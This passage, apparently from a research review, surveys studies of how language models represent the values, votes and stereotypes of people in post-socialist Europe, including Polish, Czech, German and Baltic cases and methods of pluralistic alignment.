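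Both studies test contested claims, not the values that national surveys record. How many Romanians lived in Transylvania, for example, is a question of fact, unlike whether divorce is justifiable. Neither study compared how much models and people agreed with the same statements, so it is unknown whether answers in Hungarian are closer to what Hungarians think about Transylvania. The contrast with the moral questions may come from what people write. Ukrainian and Russian news articles explicitly make opposing claims about the war, which a model can learn like any other claims. Few authors state how justifiable they find divorce, let alone how their whole country would answer.

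### Models built in or adapted for the region

If changing the prompt is not enough, one could use a model built for the region. Poland has Bielik, from the open-source group SpeakLeash, and PLLuM, from a consortium of research institutions. The INSAIT institute in Sofia developed BgGPT for Bulgarian, and the Russian companies Sber and Yandex developed GigaChat and YandexGPT. Other developers have adapted foreign models to Ukrainian or Russian. Supporters often present such models as a matter of national sovereignty. A model made for Ukrainians may still not reflect their outlook.

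*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested that assumption on Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and three versions of it with additional training. Lapa and MamayLM, which was made by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, were trained for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. The researchers asked all four models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed narratives, including the status of Crimea, the killings in Bucha and Vladimir Putin's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". For each narrative, the models had to divide 100 per cent of probability between two opposing accounts.

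Of the models tested, a Ukrainian-oriented one resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented Saiga rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the training text's make-up and languages and the prompt's format matter more than a model's supposed national affiliation. The study tested too few models to show that Russian-oriented models generally reject Russian claims. But a developer's nationality or purpose clearly can't replace testing, and a model adapted to Ukrainian may need testing in Russian too, since many Ukrainians use both languages.

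These narratives, like Chupilkin's statements, are claims about politics and history, so a model could reject all of them and still misrepresent how Ukrainians feel about religion or the state.

#### Bielik and the importance of God

Czolgowski and Iyasele scored the Polish model Bielik (11 billion parameters) against survey data on values, alongside the American Gemma 3 (12 billion) and the Chinese Qwen3 (4 billion). Their test used a single WVS question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the models' answers with Slovak data because the seventh WVS wave omits Poland, but they could have used Polish data from the EVS, which asked the same question in 2017. Slovaks and Poles share a Catholic heritage and a communist past, but they may still answer differently.

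The researchers described 63 types of people to the models by country, sex, age group and education, and asked the models to give 100 answers as each type. They measured the gap between the simulated and real answers as the Wasserstein distance divided by 9, the largest gap the scale allows. A result of 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Slovakia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.249 | 0.288 | 0.173 |
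| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.286 | 0.348 | 0.436 |

None of the models did best on its own country or the nearest substitute. Bielik was 0.249 from the Slovaks, or 2.2 points on the ten-point scale, and 0.288 from the Americans. It came closest to the Chinese, at 0.173. Qwen was further from the Chinese than any model was from any other nationality, because it described the Chinese as fairly religious.

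Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute Bielik's Chinese result mainly to how the answers are distributed. In China 52 per cent of respondents chose 1, and the average was 2.8. A model that always answered 1 would be wrong by an average of 1.8 points, a distance of 0.20, which is not much worse than Bielik's. No single answer can do that well when a population is divided. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, a model that always answered 5 would be wrong by an average of 2.5 points, a distance of 0.28. Slovak answers vary slightly more than an even spread would, and Americans are split, with 39 per cent choosing 10 and a smaller group choosing 1.

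Language models tend to repeat one answer, which fits the data from China but not from any other country in the test. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, Bielik answered 5 in 90 per cent of cases, whereas 37 per cent of the real men chose 10. The distance between its answers and theirs was 0.365.

The shape of the distribution is only part of the explanation, though, because repeating one answer gives a close match for China only if that answer is a low number. Bielik picked a low number, but Qwen did not. Gemma must have picked one too, although the paper says that it answered 7 for almost everyone regardless of country. A constant 7 would be at least 4.2 points from the Chinese average, which is a distance of about 0.47, but Gemma's distance was only 0.199. Bielik's and Gemma's answers evidently reflected to some extent how secular China is.

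Comparing models on the same country is a fairer test of regional advantage, because the shape of the answers is the same for all of them. Bielik was the most accurate of the three models in every country. Its lead over Gemma, a model of similar size, was 0.057 for Slovaks, 0.026 for the Chinese and 0.005 for Americans. One would expect this pattern if Polish training had made Bielik better at representing central Europeans, but one question and one substitute country are thin evidence. An American model can also do well in the region. In an earlier study by one of the same researchers, Czechs and Americans were among the groups that Google's small Gemma 2 represented most accurately, and it was much less accurate for Libyans, Nigerians and Indians.

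Czolgowski and Iyasele then tried to correct Bielik's errors on the five types of people it simulated least accurately, all of them American. For each type, they took 236 WVS questions on subjects other than religion and paired each question with the group's most common answer, which gave 1,180 examples. They trained Bielik on these with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. The training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

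On the question about God, which was not in the training examples, Bielik's average distance from the five groups fell by 16.8 per cent, and it moved closer to all five. So training on answers about politics and family life had taught the model something about how religious these Americans are, or at least had made it less likely to answer 5. But after the training, the groups it simulated worst were all elderly Chinese and no longer included any of the original five.

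This training included no Slovak or Polish answers, so it does not show how such answers would have affected Bielik. The choice of examples would matter in such a test, because training a model on only each group's most common answer can bring its answers closer to the group's typical position but cannot teach it how much people within the group disagree. Slovaks are deeply divided over God, and missing that disagreement is a large part of the model's error.

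## Differences within each country

Divisions over God like Slovakia's are common. Post-socialist societies are also divided between people who remember communism and people who don't, between cities and villages, and between majorities and minorities. A model can match a country's average answer and still be wrong about the groups on both sides of a division.

Suppose that half the adults in a country grew up under communism and half did not. On the WVS question about ownership of business, where 10 means complete support for more government ownership, the older half averages 8 and the younger half 3, so the national average is 5.5. A model that gives 5.5 for both generations matches the national average but is wrong by 2.5 points for each generation. A model that reverses the generations, with 3 for the old and 8 for the young, also averages 5.5. Its error would affect the national average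 only as the population changed. Once the older generation had shrunk to 40 per cent of adults, the true average would be 5.0 and the model's 6.0, so the model would show support for state ownership rising when it was falling.

Wang found that models do very badly at matching individuals in 30 European countries. Models could still be right about groups, because errors about individuals may cancel out across many people with similar backgrounds.

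### Reconstructing a Czech election

The most detailed test of this inside a post-socialist country is *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026). The paper tried to reconstruct the Czech parliamentary election of October 2021 from the profiles of 3,880 respondents to a survey called "Society of Distrust". The survey aimed to represent the adult population and asked respondents how they had voted.

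Each profile contained ten details: gender, age, education, region, district, size of municipality, employment, household income, how respondents rated their own standard of living, and how interested they were in politics. The researchers deliberately left out opinions on matters such as NATO and the war in Ukraine, and the profiles did not include religion or ethnicity. One profile described a 43-year-old man who worked full-time, had left school without the final examination, lived in a village of under 1,000 people in the Beroun district and was not very interested in politics. The prompts were in Czech and ended just before the person said how they had voted.

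Four OpenAI models completed the profiles: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. For each person, the models estimated the probability of having voted and, if the person had voted, the probability of each of nine choices, including "other". The researchers multiplied the probability of voting by the probability of each choice. For example, if a model gave someone an 80 per cent chance of voting and, in that case, a 50 per cent chance of choosing ANO, Andrej Babiš's populist party, that person added 0.4 votes to ANO's total.

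The best models missed the official vote shares by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. Over nine choices, that assigns about 11 per cent of all votes to the wrong party. The GPT-4o models did about as well as the late-summer polls of three Czech agencies, STEM, Median and Kantar. But the pollsters had a harder job, because they polled before some voters changed their minds, whereas the models had learned from text written after the election. According to a post-election analysis by the Czech institute PAQ Research, about 370,000 voters moved from the alliance of the Pirates and Mayors to the centre-right alliance SPOLU in the last phase of the campaign.

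#### What the models already knew

Neruda and colleagues checked this prior knowledge with two baselines. In one, the model answered as an unspecified resident of Czechia and said how they had voted. In the other, the researchers asked the model directly for the turnout and the result. GPT-4.1's direct answers were off by 0.5 points on average, a fifth of the error of the best simulations. It had evidently learned the result, so a close match with the national vote is poor evidence that a model represents Czech voters accurately. The researchers accept that the profiles did not always improve on the models' prior knowledge of the national total, but argue that they also show which kinds of people support which parties.

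GPT-4o's simulated voters formed two plausible blocs. Support for SPOLU correlated with support for the Pirates and Mayors (0.76). Support for ANO correlated with support for the far-right SPD (0.65) and the Communists (0.53), and had a strong negative correlation with support for the Pirates and Mayors (−0.81). The official results of the same election by municipality show the same two blocs, and PAQ Research found almost no voters moving between ANO and the Pirates and Mayors.

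A model could also reproduce these blocs by relying on clichés. Czech journalists often describe ANO's voters as older and poorer and the Pirates' voters as young and educated. A model that applied those descriptions to everybody would put the parties in the right blocs but exaggerate the differences between their voters. Age and education had the largest effects on all four models' predictions, so the models did use these details, but they may not have used them correctly.

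#### Which voters the models misread

Neruda and colleagues found that errors were fairly similar across Czechia's 14 regions, including Prague, and slightly higher where turnout is volatile. They chart the share each party received but do not analyse errors by party or compare them between groups such as pensioners and students.

The clearest failure concerned non-voters. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61 per cent of respondents a zero probability of having voted, which excluded them from its simulated election, although about 65 per cent of the electorate turned out. GPT-4o-mini gave a zero probability to fewer than 3 per cent of respondents, and the two large models gave it to none.

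The researchers had reasons to expect problems in simulating two other groups. Earlier work had found that cynicism about politics predicts support for the party ANO better than age, income or education do, so a demographic profile leaves out much of what predicts an ANO vote. The researchers also warn that models tend to reflect the views of liberal, well-off and educated people, which could distort the simulation of older, less educated and more conservative voters. Neither concern is a finding about these models.

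Even a full breakdown would be limited evidence about values, because votes are unusually easy to simulate. Thousands of articles link age, education and region to parties, but few link them to trust in the courts. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT was much less accurate on public opinion than on vote choice. Votes can also be hard to simulate. Neruda and colleagues contrast their result with *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024), whose predictions for the 2024 European Parliament elections were poor, and uneven across countries and languages. Models are less likely to have learned the result of such a recent election.

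The "Society of Distrust" survey has more than 130 questions, including some on trust in institutions and belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest testing whether models correctly describe how those attitudes vary with region and education. That test would be a much better guide to values than the election was.

### East and West Germans

*Analysis of the 2024 European Elections in Germany*, by Schläger, Katsioulis and Engels, points out that eastern and western Germans still voted very differently in that election. A simulation of Germany therefore needs to show a difference of the right size between them.

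*Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with those of East and West Germans in an election survey that asked people to name the most important problem facing Germany. The researchers gave the models, in German, a respondent's age, gender, education, vocational training, preferred party and region (East or West), then sorted the replies into 16 topics. Their main model was Llama 2, which is now very old. Over ten survey rounds from 2019 to 2021, its answers matched those of East Germans less well than those of West Germans.

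It also exaggerated the difference between them. The table gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly a personal detail is linked to the problem people name, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

| Personal detail | Real respondents | Llama 2, full profile | Llama 2, this detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| East or West | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Preferred party | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Education | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
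| Age | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Among real Germans, living in the East or the West made little difference to the answer. Llama 2 greatly exaggerated that difference when the prompt contained only the region, and somewhat less when it contained the full profile. Models therefore do not always flatten differences, although Wang's small models did make whole countries too similar.

Ma and colleagues also found that Llama 2 matched supporters of the Left and the Greens better than expected, given how varied each group's answers were, and supporters of the right-wing AfD worse. The AfD and the Left are both strongest in eastern Germany, so how well the model represented easterners probably depended on which party they supported.

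#### Stereotypes about East Germans

In a better-known experiment from 2024, Anna Kruspe and Mila Stillman of Munich University of Applied Sciences instead asked models to rate the people of each of the 16 federal states on qualities such as diligence, attractiveness, arrogance and xenophobia. According to *Research*, an article on the German technology news site heise, the models gave East Germans lower scores on both good and bad qualities, rating them as both less hard-working and less lazy.

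Kruspe and Stillman then asked about average body temperature, which doesn't vary by state. Several models gave a lower temperature for easterners. The exception was GPT-4, which gave every state the same temperature, though it was normal when the question was in German and too low when it was in English. Stillman attributes the bias to the models having learned that figures for some areas are lower. That would make sense if much of the text comparing East and West is about wages, wealth and productivity, which are usually lower in the East. Telling the models to ignore a person's origin did not reliably remove the bias.

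These ratings are stereotypes about East Germans, not predictions of what East Germans would say about themselves, so they cannot be checked against a values survey. A model could rate Saxons as unlikeable and still predict accurately how many of them want the state to reduce income differences. Kruspe and Stillman worry about a different practical danger, that a model used for job applications or credit checks might mark down an eastern applicant for no good reason.

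A model that tends to give the East lower numbers could still distort survey simulations. On the WVS ownership question, a low number means support for private business. If a model lowered every eastern score regardless of the question, it would make easterners look more pro-market than they are, although they have historically wanted more from the state than westerners do. Nobody seems to have tested this.

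No one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models either. According to SCE's *How politically neutral is AI really?*, Kruspe's later study with Buket Kurtulus examined how models judge the 38 political statements in a voting-advice tool for the 2025 German election. The closest newer work is *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which found negative stereotypes of dialect speakers in all the models it covered, including GPT-5 Mini. The bias was stronger when the prompt called people dialect speakers than when it showed them using dialect. This suggests that newer models still stereotype Germans by how they speak, but it does not suggest that they are still biased against the East, since people speak dialects in both East and West.

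*Detecting Latent Linguistic Traces of Phantom Borders in Large Language Models* (Süß, 2026) tested whether a recent model, GPT-5.1, recognises East German writing. Süß collected 11,856 local newspaper articles, removed the place names and had the model guess whether each came from the East or the West. It was right 72 per cent of the time, though some of that success may be due to names that the automatic removal missed, such as those of streets and sports clubs. When the signs of an eastern origin were weak, GPT-5.1 tended to guess West. If it makes the same assumption about its users, it will give East Germans answers meant for West Germans unless they mention where they live.

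### Generations, religion and the countryside

There is little evidence on differences between generations. Ma and colleagues found that Llama 2 matched older Germans less well than younger ones on average, although no age group did best in every survey round. Their oldest group was 60 and over, so the eastern Germans in it had been adults for years when the Berlin Wall fell. But the researchers did not separate older easterners from older westerners, so the result could reflect old age as easily as memories of communism.

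No study seems to have compared models with surveys on each generation's attitudes to the state or the market in a post-socialist country. A researcher could adapt the design that Pop-Eleches and Tucker used on people by asking a model how Romanians and Spaniards born in 1945 and in 1995 feel about state ownership, then checking the four answers against survey data. If the model gave both countries the same gap between old and young, it would have captured an effect of ageing but not the effect of communism.

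There is slightly more evidence on differences between town and country, because the Czech profiles included the size of the municipality and the models' predictions varied with it. It is unknown whether those predictions were as accurate for villagers as for city dwellers. Wightman and colleagues found that models' default answers fit some religious denominations better than others across Europe, but that does not show whether a model told to answer as a Pole can distinguish the views of a weekly churchgoer from those of someone who never goes. Neither the Czech nor the German profiles included religion.

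### Minorities

The Baltic states have many Russian speakers, and if their views differ from the majority's, a national average cannot represent both groups. According to figures cited in *A Few Observations About State-Centric Online Propaganda* (2021), about 34 per cent of people in Latvia, 30 per cent in Estonia and 8 per cent in Lithuania speak Russian at home. No study seems to have tested how well language models represent these Russian speakers as a group.

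Chupilkin's comparison of languages comes closest, but it scores Latvia only in Latvian, so it omits how models answer the country's Russian speakers. Someone in Riga who writes in Russian may get much the same answer as someone in Moscow, even though the two may view the war quite differently. This could be tested directly, because the EVS interviewed people in Latvia in both Latvian and Russian. A third of a sample of 1,200 would be about 400 Russian speakers, enough for a rough comparison.

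Hungarian speakers in Romania are in a similar position. One in Cluj may get the same account of some historical disputes as one in Budapest. Cocu and colleagues found that models' answers in Romanian differed most from their answers in Hungarian, with especially large differences on whether a Latin-speaking population had stayed in Dacia and on Michael the Brave, who briefly ruled Wallachia, Moldavia and Transylvania together in 1600.

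No one seems to have measured how well language models represent the values of Roma. An article on the Croatian website romi.hr describes its author putting common accusations about Roma to a chatbot. The chatbot attributed high crime rates in some communities to poverty, exclusion and discrimination, and cautioned against judging a whole people by personal stories. This is only one conversation, and a model that rejects an openly stated prejudice may still apply it when nobody mentions it.

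Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found that every model they examined produced harmful stereotypes, and that these shifted with the language of the prompt towards groups that are prominent targets where that language is spoken. A test for prejudice against Roma would therefore need prompts in languages such as Romanian, Slovak and Bulgarian, because a model that shows no prejudice in English might still show it in those languages.

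Measuring how well models represent the views of Roma themselves would be harder, because ordinary national surveys include so few of them. If Roma made up 5 per cent of a country's population and interviewers reached them in proportion, a sample of 1,000 people would include 50 Roma. If half of those 50 gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a good model from a fairly bad one.

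## What pluralistic alignment would need

Alignment training usually teaches a model one preferred way to answer a question, even when its users disagree about the answer. Pluralistic alignment aims to represent that disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a given population does. A method that achieves one of these for Bulgarians can still fail at the others.

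### One question in three forms

Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, requires a chatbot's response to cover every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If a Bulgarian asks whether the state should own large firms, the response might give the case for private ownership, for keeping only railways and power grids in state hands, and for state ownership of large industry in general.

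*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) scores a response that presents several views on coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in the response, and validity is the share of the response's views that people actually hold. If Bulgarians hold four distinct views and the response contains three of them, plus one that nobody holds, both scores are 0.75. Without the validity score, a model could score well by listing every position it can generate.

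Both scores depend on whose views define the range. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping its answers, and polling people on which answers are reasonable. If the people polled are Americans, the range could leave out a position that many Bulgarians hold. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four that clearly tested Overton pluralism against the views of an actual population, and none of those four set a separate range for a country or for a group within one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single small model to present several perspectives, but better training does not determine whose perspectives the model should present.

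Steerable pluralism concerns requests for a particular view. If the Bulgarian asks for the argument that a worker from a privatised factory might make, the response should follow from that worker's outlook. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes cultural alignment as steerable pluralism, so most tests of a model's answers for a named country test steerability. Steering towards a nationality is awkward, though, because being Bulgarian does not commit anyone to a view on state ownership.

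Wu and Bodhwani measure whether steering worked by comparing two distances:

Δ = D(default answers, Bulgarians' answers) − D(answers as a Bulgarian, Bulgarians' answers)

D can be any measure of the distance between distributions. If the default answers are 0.30 from the Bulgarian survey results and the steered answers are 0.20 from them, Δ is 0.10. Δ is negative if the word "Bulgarian" moves the model's answers away from the survey results, however much it changes them.

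Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as the population does. Suppose that 35 per cent of Bulgarians favour private ownership, 25 per cent are undecided and 40 per cent favour state ownership. Over 1,000 runs, the model should give these answers about 350, 250 and 400 times. A researcher who wants a silicon sample needs this, but a Bulgarian who asks a chatbot about ownership would get an answer that depends on chance. For that user, a response that covers all three positions and states how many people hold each would be more useful.

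### Remedies tested in 59 countries

Jian and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ways to improve models' answers about named countries. They divided respondents from 59 countries in the seventh WVS wave into 2,420 groups, each defined by country and two of four characteristics (gender, age, education and income). One group might be women aged 18 to 24 in Serbia. Nine open models from 2023 and 2024 then answered 160 questions as members of each group.

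The researchers averaged accuracy (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) within each of 11 subject areas, then across the areas, and finally across each country's groups to get its score. They measured equality with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the country scores divided by their mean. A lower coefficient means the model's accuracy varies less between countries.

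GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model, averaging 0.739, but its accuracy differed by 0.14 between its best and worst countries, and its coefficient was 0.049. ChatGLM3-6B was the most even across countries, with a coefficient of 0.029, but its average accuracy was only 0.675. A model that was equally bad everywhere would get a perfect equality score, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

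The groups could be as small as 11 people. In a group of that size, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 points, so part of a model's apparent error is sampling error in the survey. Country averages, which combine 34 to 47 overlapping groups, are more reliable.

Ten post-socialist countries took part: Czechia, Slovakia, Romania, Serbia, Ukraine, Russia, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Jian and colleagues report each country's score only as a shade on a map. Accuracy was generally higher in Europe, North America and Australia than in the Middle East, and it rose with national income, internet use and the quality of government. If that pattern holds, accuracy should be higher for Czechia than for Tajikistan, but the correlations do not establish how the ten countries rank.

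The errors tended to be in the same direction. Over 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans. GLM-4-9B's estimate was around 40 per cent for both. It missed the near-consensus among Iraqis, and a model could make the same error about Georgians' belief in God.

The table shows how some of the remedies affected Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models Wang had tested on 30 European countries. Each row covers all 59 countries.

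| Change to the model or prompt | Average accuracy | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 0.045 |
| Related survey answers, found by shared words | 0.608 | 0.040 |
| Related survey answers, found with a query the model expanded | 0.573 | 0.072 |
| Preference training with human ratings, DPO | 0.514 | 0.064 |
| Preference training with GPT ratings, DPO | 0.511 | 0.065 |
| Preference training with human ratings, GRPO | 0.529 | 0.048 |
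| Preference training with GPT ratings, GRPO | 0.520 | 0.044 |

#### More information in the prompt

The most successful remedy was to add three real survey results for the same group to the prompt. Before a question about the importance of family, for instance, the prompt might include how likely group members are to call friends, religion and work very important. In GLM-4-9B, choosing the three results by shared words raised accuracy from 0.739 to 0.768 and nearly halved the coefficient, from 0.049 to 0.026. In Llama 2, however, accuracy mostly fell.

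When Qwen2.5-7B used its own words to expand the search query for extra results, accuracy still rose, but the differences between countries grew by more than half. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions shaped the query, so the search returned results that confirmed them.

A second test used four modules of the International Social Survey Programme and 20 countries, more than half of them European. Adding survey results found by word matching raised average accuracy across the nine models from 0.598 to 0.648, so the benefit is not limited to one questionnaire. The method still requires a survey of the group in question.

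#### Language and preference training

Prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually raised accuracy for countries that speak those languages, a more favourable result than most earlier studies had found. When asked in English to choose between freedom and security as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B always chose freedom. In Arabic it chose security 79 per cent of the time, close to the 90 per cent of Jordanians who do. For half of the eight models, however, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which shifted the inequality in accuracy instead of reducing it. The experiment included no post-socialist country.

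Jian and colleagues compared a version of Llama 2 with versions that had received further training on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, including Russian and Serbian, the two from post-socialist societies, but accuracy on some questions stayed the same or fell. Accuracy for Arabic speakers rose by 3.4 per cent in Morocco and fell by 1.2 per cent in Jordan. The same training can evidently affect accuracy differently in countries that share a language, which matters for Russian because people in Belarus and Kazakhstan also use it.

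Preference training with DPO or GRPO produced no systematic gain in accuracy or equality across the five models tested. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO has it write several answers and rewards those that a separate model scores higher. With either method, training on human ratings usually preserved accuracy better than training on GPT's ratings, but its advantage on equality was inconsistent.

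This is a fair warning about ordinary preference training, but a weak test of what training on regional preferences could achieve. The ratings came from a general collection about helpful and harmless chatbot behaviour, which would not teach a model how Serbs differ from Slovaks.

### Matching a country without flattening it

A more direct approach is to train models on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this with six small models, using WVS data from 14 countries, including Russia, Serbia and Tajikistan. They trained each model on 20 people's answers to 31 questions per country, then tested it on the same questions with 80 other people per country. The prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

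For questions with ordered answers, their alignment score is the same as Wightman and colleagues' except that it divides by one less than the number of options, so answers at opposite ends of a scale get 0. For unordered answers, the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To measure diversity, they use the same formula to compare the model's answers for people from different countries with each other, then subtract the result from 1. They multiply both scores by 100.

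Training raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in all of them. Real respondents scored 37.9 on diversity. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points in alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, and it gave practically the same answers for Serbs, Tajiks and Americans.

Part of this loss comes from the test's use of greedy decoding, under which a model that had correctly learned a 60–40 split would still give the more common answer every time.

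Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, can't fully explain why answers varied less between countries after training, because the researchers also used it before training. On trust in people of another nationality, 54 per cent of people chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much". If the models had learned the right proportions, greedy decoding would not produce a minority answer every time.

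Alignment also fell for some groups even though the average rose. Training on all 14 countries lowered alignment for each model's worst-represented Nigerian group in three of the six models, from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and raised it in the other three. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, it fell in all six. The overall score rose in every version, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed these losses.

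Zhang and colleagues suspect that training confines what a model learns about cultures to a small part of its internal workings. In most of their tests, fewer than 10 per cent of the units most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. They do not treat this as proof of the cause. The 20 people per country may also have been too few to teach a model how opinion varies within a country.

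#### Keeping the proportions

One way to avoid flattening is to keep each answer's share in the training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, calculate the number of training examples for an answer as

c = round(s · K)

where s is the share of people who gave it and K is the total number of examples for the question. If 30 per cent of Russians gave an answer and K is 100, the model sees 30 examples of it. This keeps minority opinions that vanish when researchers train a model only on each group's most common answer, as they did with the Polish model Bielik. The method produced about 150,000 written question-and-answer pairs from WVS data. The trained models came close to the real countries on the cultural map, but the map compares averages, so this does not show whether the proportions survived training.

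Another method changes the model's internal calculations while it answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, first recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, while it answered as people with a given characteristic, such as a level of education. Subtracting the average state for all levels of education left a vector, d, that represents that level. They then added it back when the model simulated such a person:

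h′ = h + d + ε

Here h is the model's original internal state and ε is random noise, which makes people with the same characteristics answer differently.

For Llama 3.1-8B, the method reduced the divergence between simulated and real answers from 1.29 to 0.40, where 0 is a perfect match. It also reduced the difference in how spread out the answers were from 0.633 to 0.004. Without the noise, that difference was 0.207, so much of the added variety was random and may not come from the people who actually disagree.

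The test population was also 100 people drawn from the entire WVS, fewer than two per country on average. A good match with that sample shows that the method can imitate a varied world population, but it is little evidence that the method can imitate the population of Bulgaria or any other single country.

### Who supplied the preferences

Survey answers show what people think about the state or religion, but not which chatbot response they would prefer. Preference datasets record that choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is one of the most ambitious, with 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who rated models' responses in live conversations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to personalise models, the participants came from 75 countries. PRISM's British and American samples have 300 people each and match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

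Even if none of the remaining 900 people were British or American, the other 73 countries would average about 12 participants each. Twelve Bulgarians would be too few to represent Bulgaria, since a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. English-speaking crowdworkers are also likely to be younger and better educated than most other people in their countries, and models' default answers already suit educated people best.

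*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which about 66 per cent of comparisons are in languages other than English. Those languages are Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, so the dataset has no comparisons in Polish, Russian, Romanian or any other national language of the post-socialist countries. The paper names only one other open multilingual set of human preferences, OpenAssistant, and describes it as mainly English and Spanish. People from the region may have contributed to either set in English, but a developer would find almost no data on what they prefer in their own languages.

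Community Alignment solves a problem that a regional dataset would face, which is that a model's candidate responses to the same question tend to resemble one another. If all the candidates favour private ownership, a Bulgarian who wants the state to own the power stations has no way to express that preference, and the data will wrongly suggest that Bulgarians are satisfied with the responses on offer. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied candidates and found that models learned people's differing preferences better as a result. They also had at least ten people rate each of 2,582 prompts, which makes disagreement among raters visible.

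#### Russia as a stand-in

Some methods cover the region by using one country to represent many. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose one country for each of eight regions of the cultural map: Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. Russia is the only post-socialist country of these, and it represents all of Orthodox Europe. Spain presumably represents Poland, Croatia and other Catholic countries.

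In Pew's surveys, support for legal abortion was far higher in Bulgaria than in Russia, and lower still in Georgia, so no single country could represent all three. Russia is a particularly poor proxy on economic questions, because Russians viewed the market less favourably than Bulgarians or Ukrainians did.

The substitution could affect future models as well as the score. In this method, the trained models negotiate in pairs, each trying to keep its own principles while making proposals the other can accept. The researchers present the outcomes as possible training data for models used worldwide. A Romanian or Georgian position that Russians do not share would never enter the negotiation.

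Wang, Zhou and colleagues use languages in a similar way. They trained additional vectors on text in English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and Russian, and randomly assigned one to each simulated person. No vector was trained on Polish text, so a simulated Pole could receive the Chinese or Russian one, for example.

### Should a model share a country's majority views?

Even with better data, developers would have to decide how a model should use it. Some people think a model should adopt the majority views of the country where it is used, including on gay rights. Others think it should describe those views accurately without adopting them.

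The first argument for reflecting the values of post-socialist societies is that no default is neutral, and current defaults are closer to Swedish opinion than to Bulgarian. Georgians might reasonably ask why a company in California should decide which of their moral opinions are acceptable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn that widespread use of such models could strengthen already dominant values and entrench contested moral beliefs. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model which cannot depart from one outlook is of little practical use to people who do not share it.

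Matching a population's answers exactly would produce odd results, though. A model that matched Pew's 2019 result for Bulgaria would answer yes to about a third of the Bulgarians who asked whether society should accept homosexuality, and no to most of the others. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be more consistent, but it would tell every gay Bulgarian that society should not accept them. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a model which matches a population will repeat common opinions even when they are harmful, and they suggest limiting it to a range of reasonable answers.

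That limit leaves open who decides what is reasonable. If local support determines it, opposition to gay rights counts as reasonable in Georgia but perhaps not in Sweden. If the developer sets the limit, the decision returns to the company in California. Presenting both sides can also suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced when it is not, for example on whether homosexuality is an illness. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each answer has, but note that models are poor at this.

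A majority is also hard to identify. Someone who writes in Russian may live in Moscow, Minsk or Riga. Majorities also change, as Polish opinion on abortion did after 2020, and a model trained on an older survey would still reproduce the view most people had given up. In Russia, some people may give the majority answer in surveys because they are afraid to give another.

Describing opinion avoids some of these problems. A chatbot doesn't have to side with the majority of Russians to report how few of them say that society should accept homosexuality. The description may matter most to people who disagree with the majority. A gay teenager in Georgia deciding whether to tell their parents needs a realistic idea of how people there tend to react. A model could give dangerous advice if it assumed Swedish attitudes, or if it adopted the majority's view and told the teenager to be ashamed.

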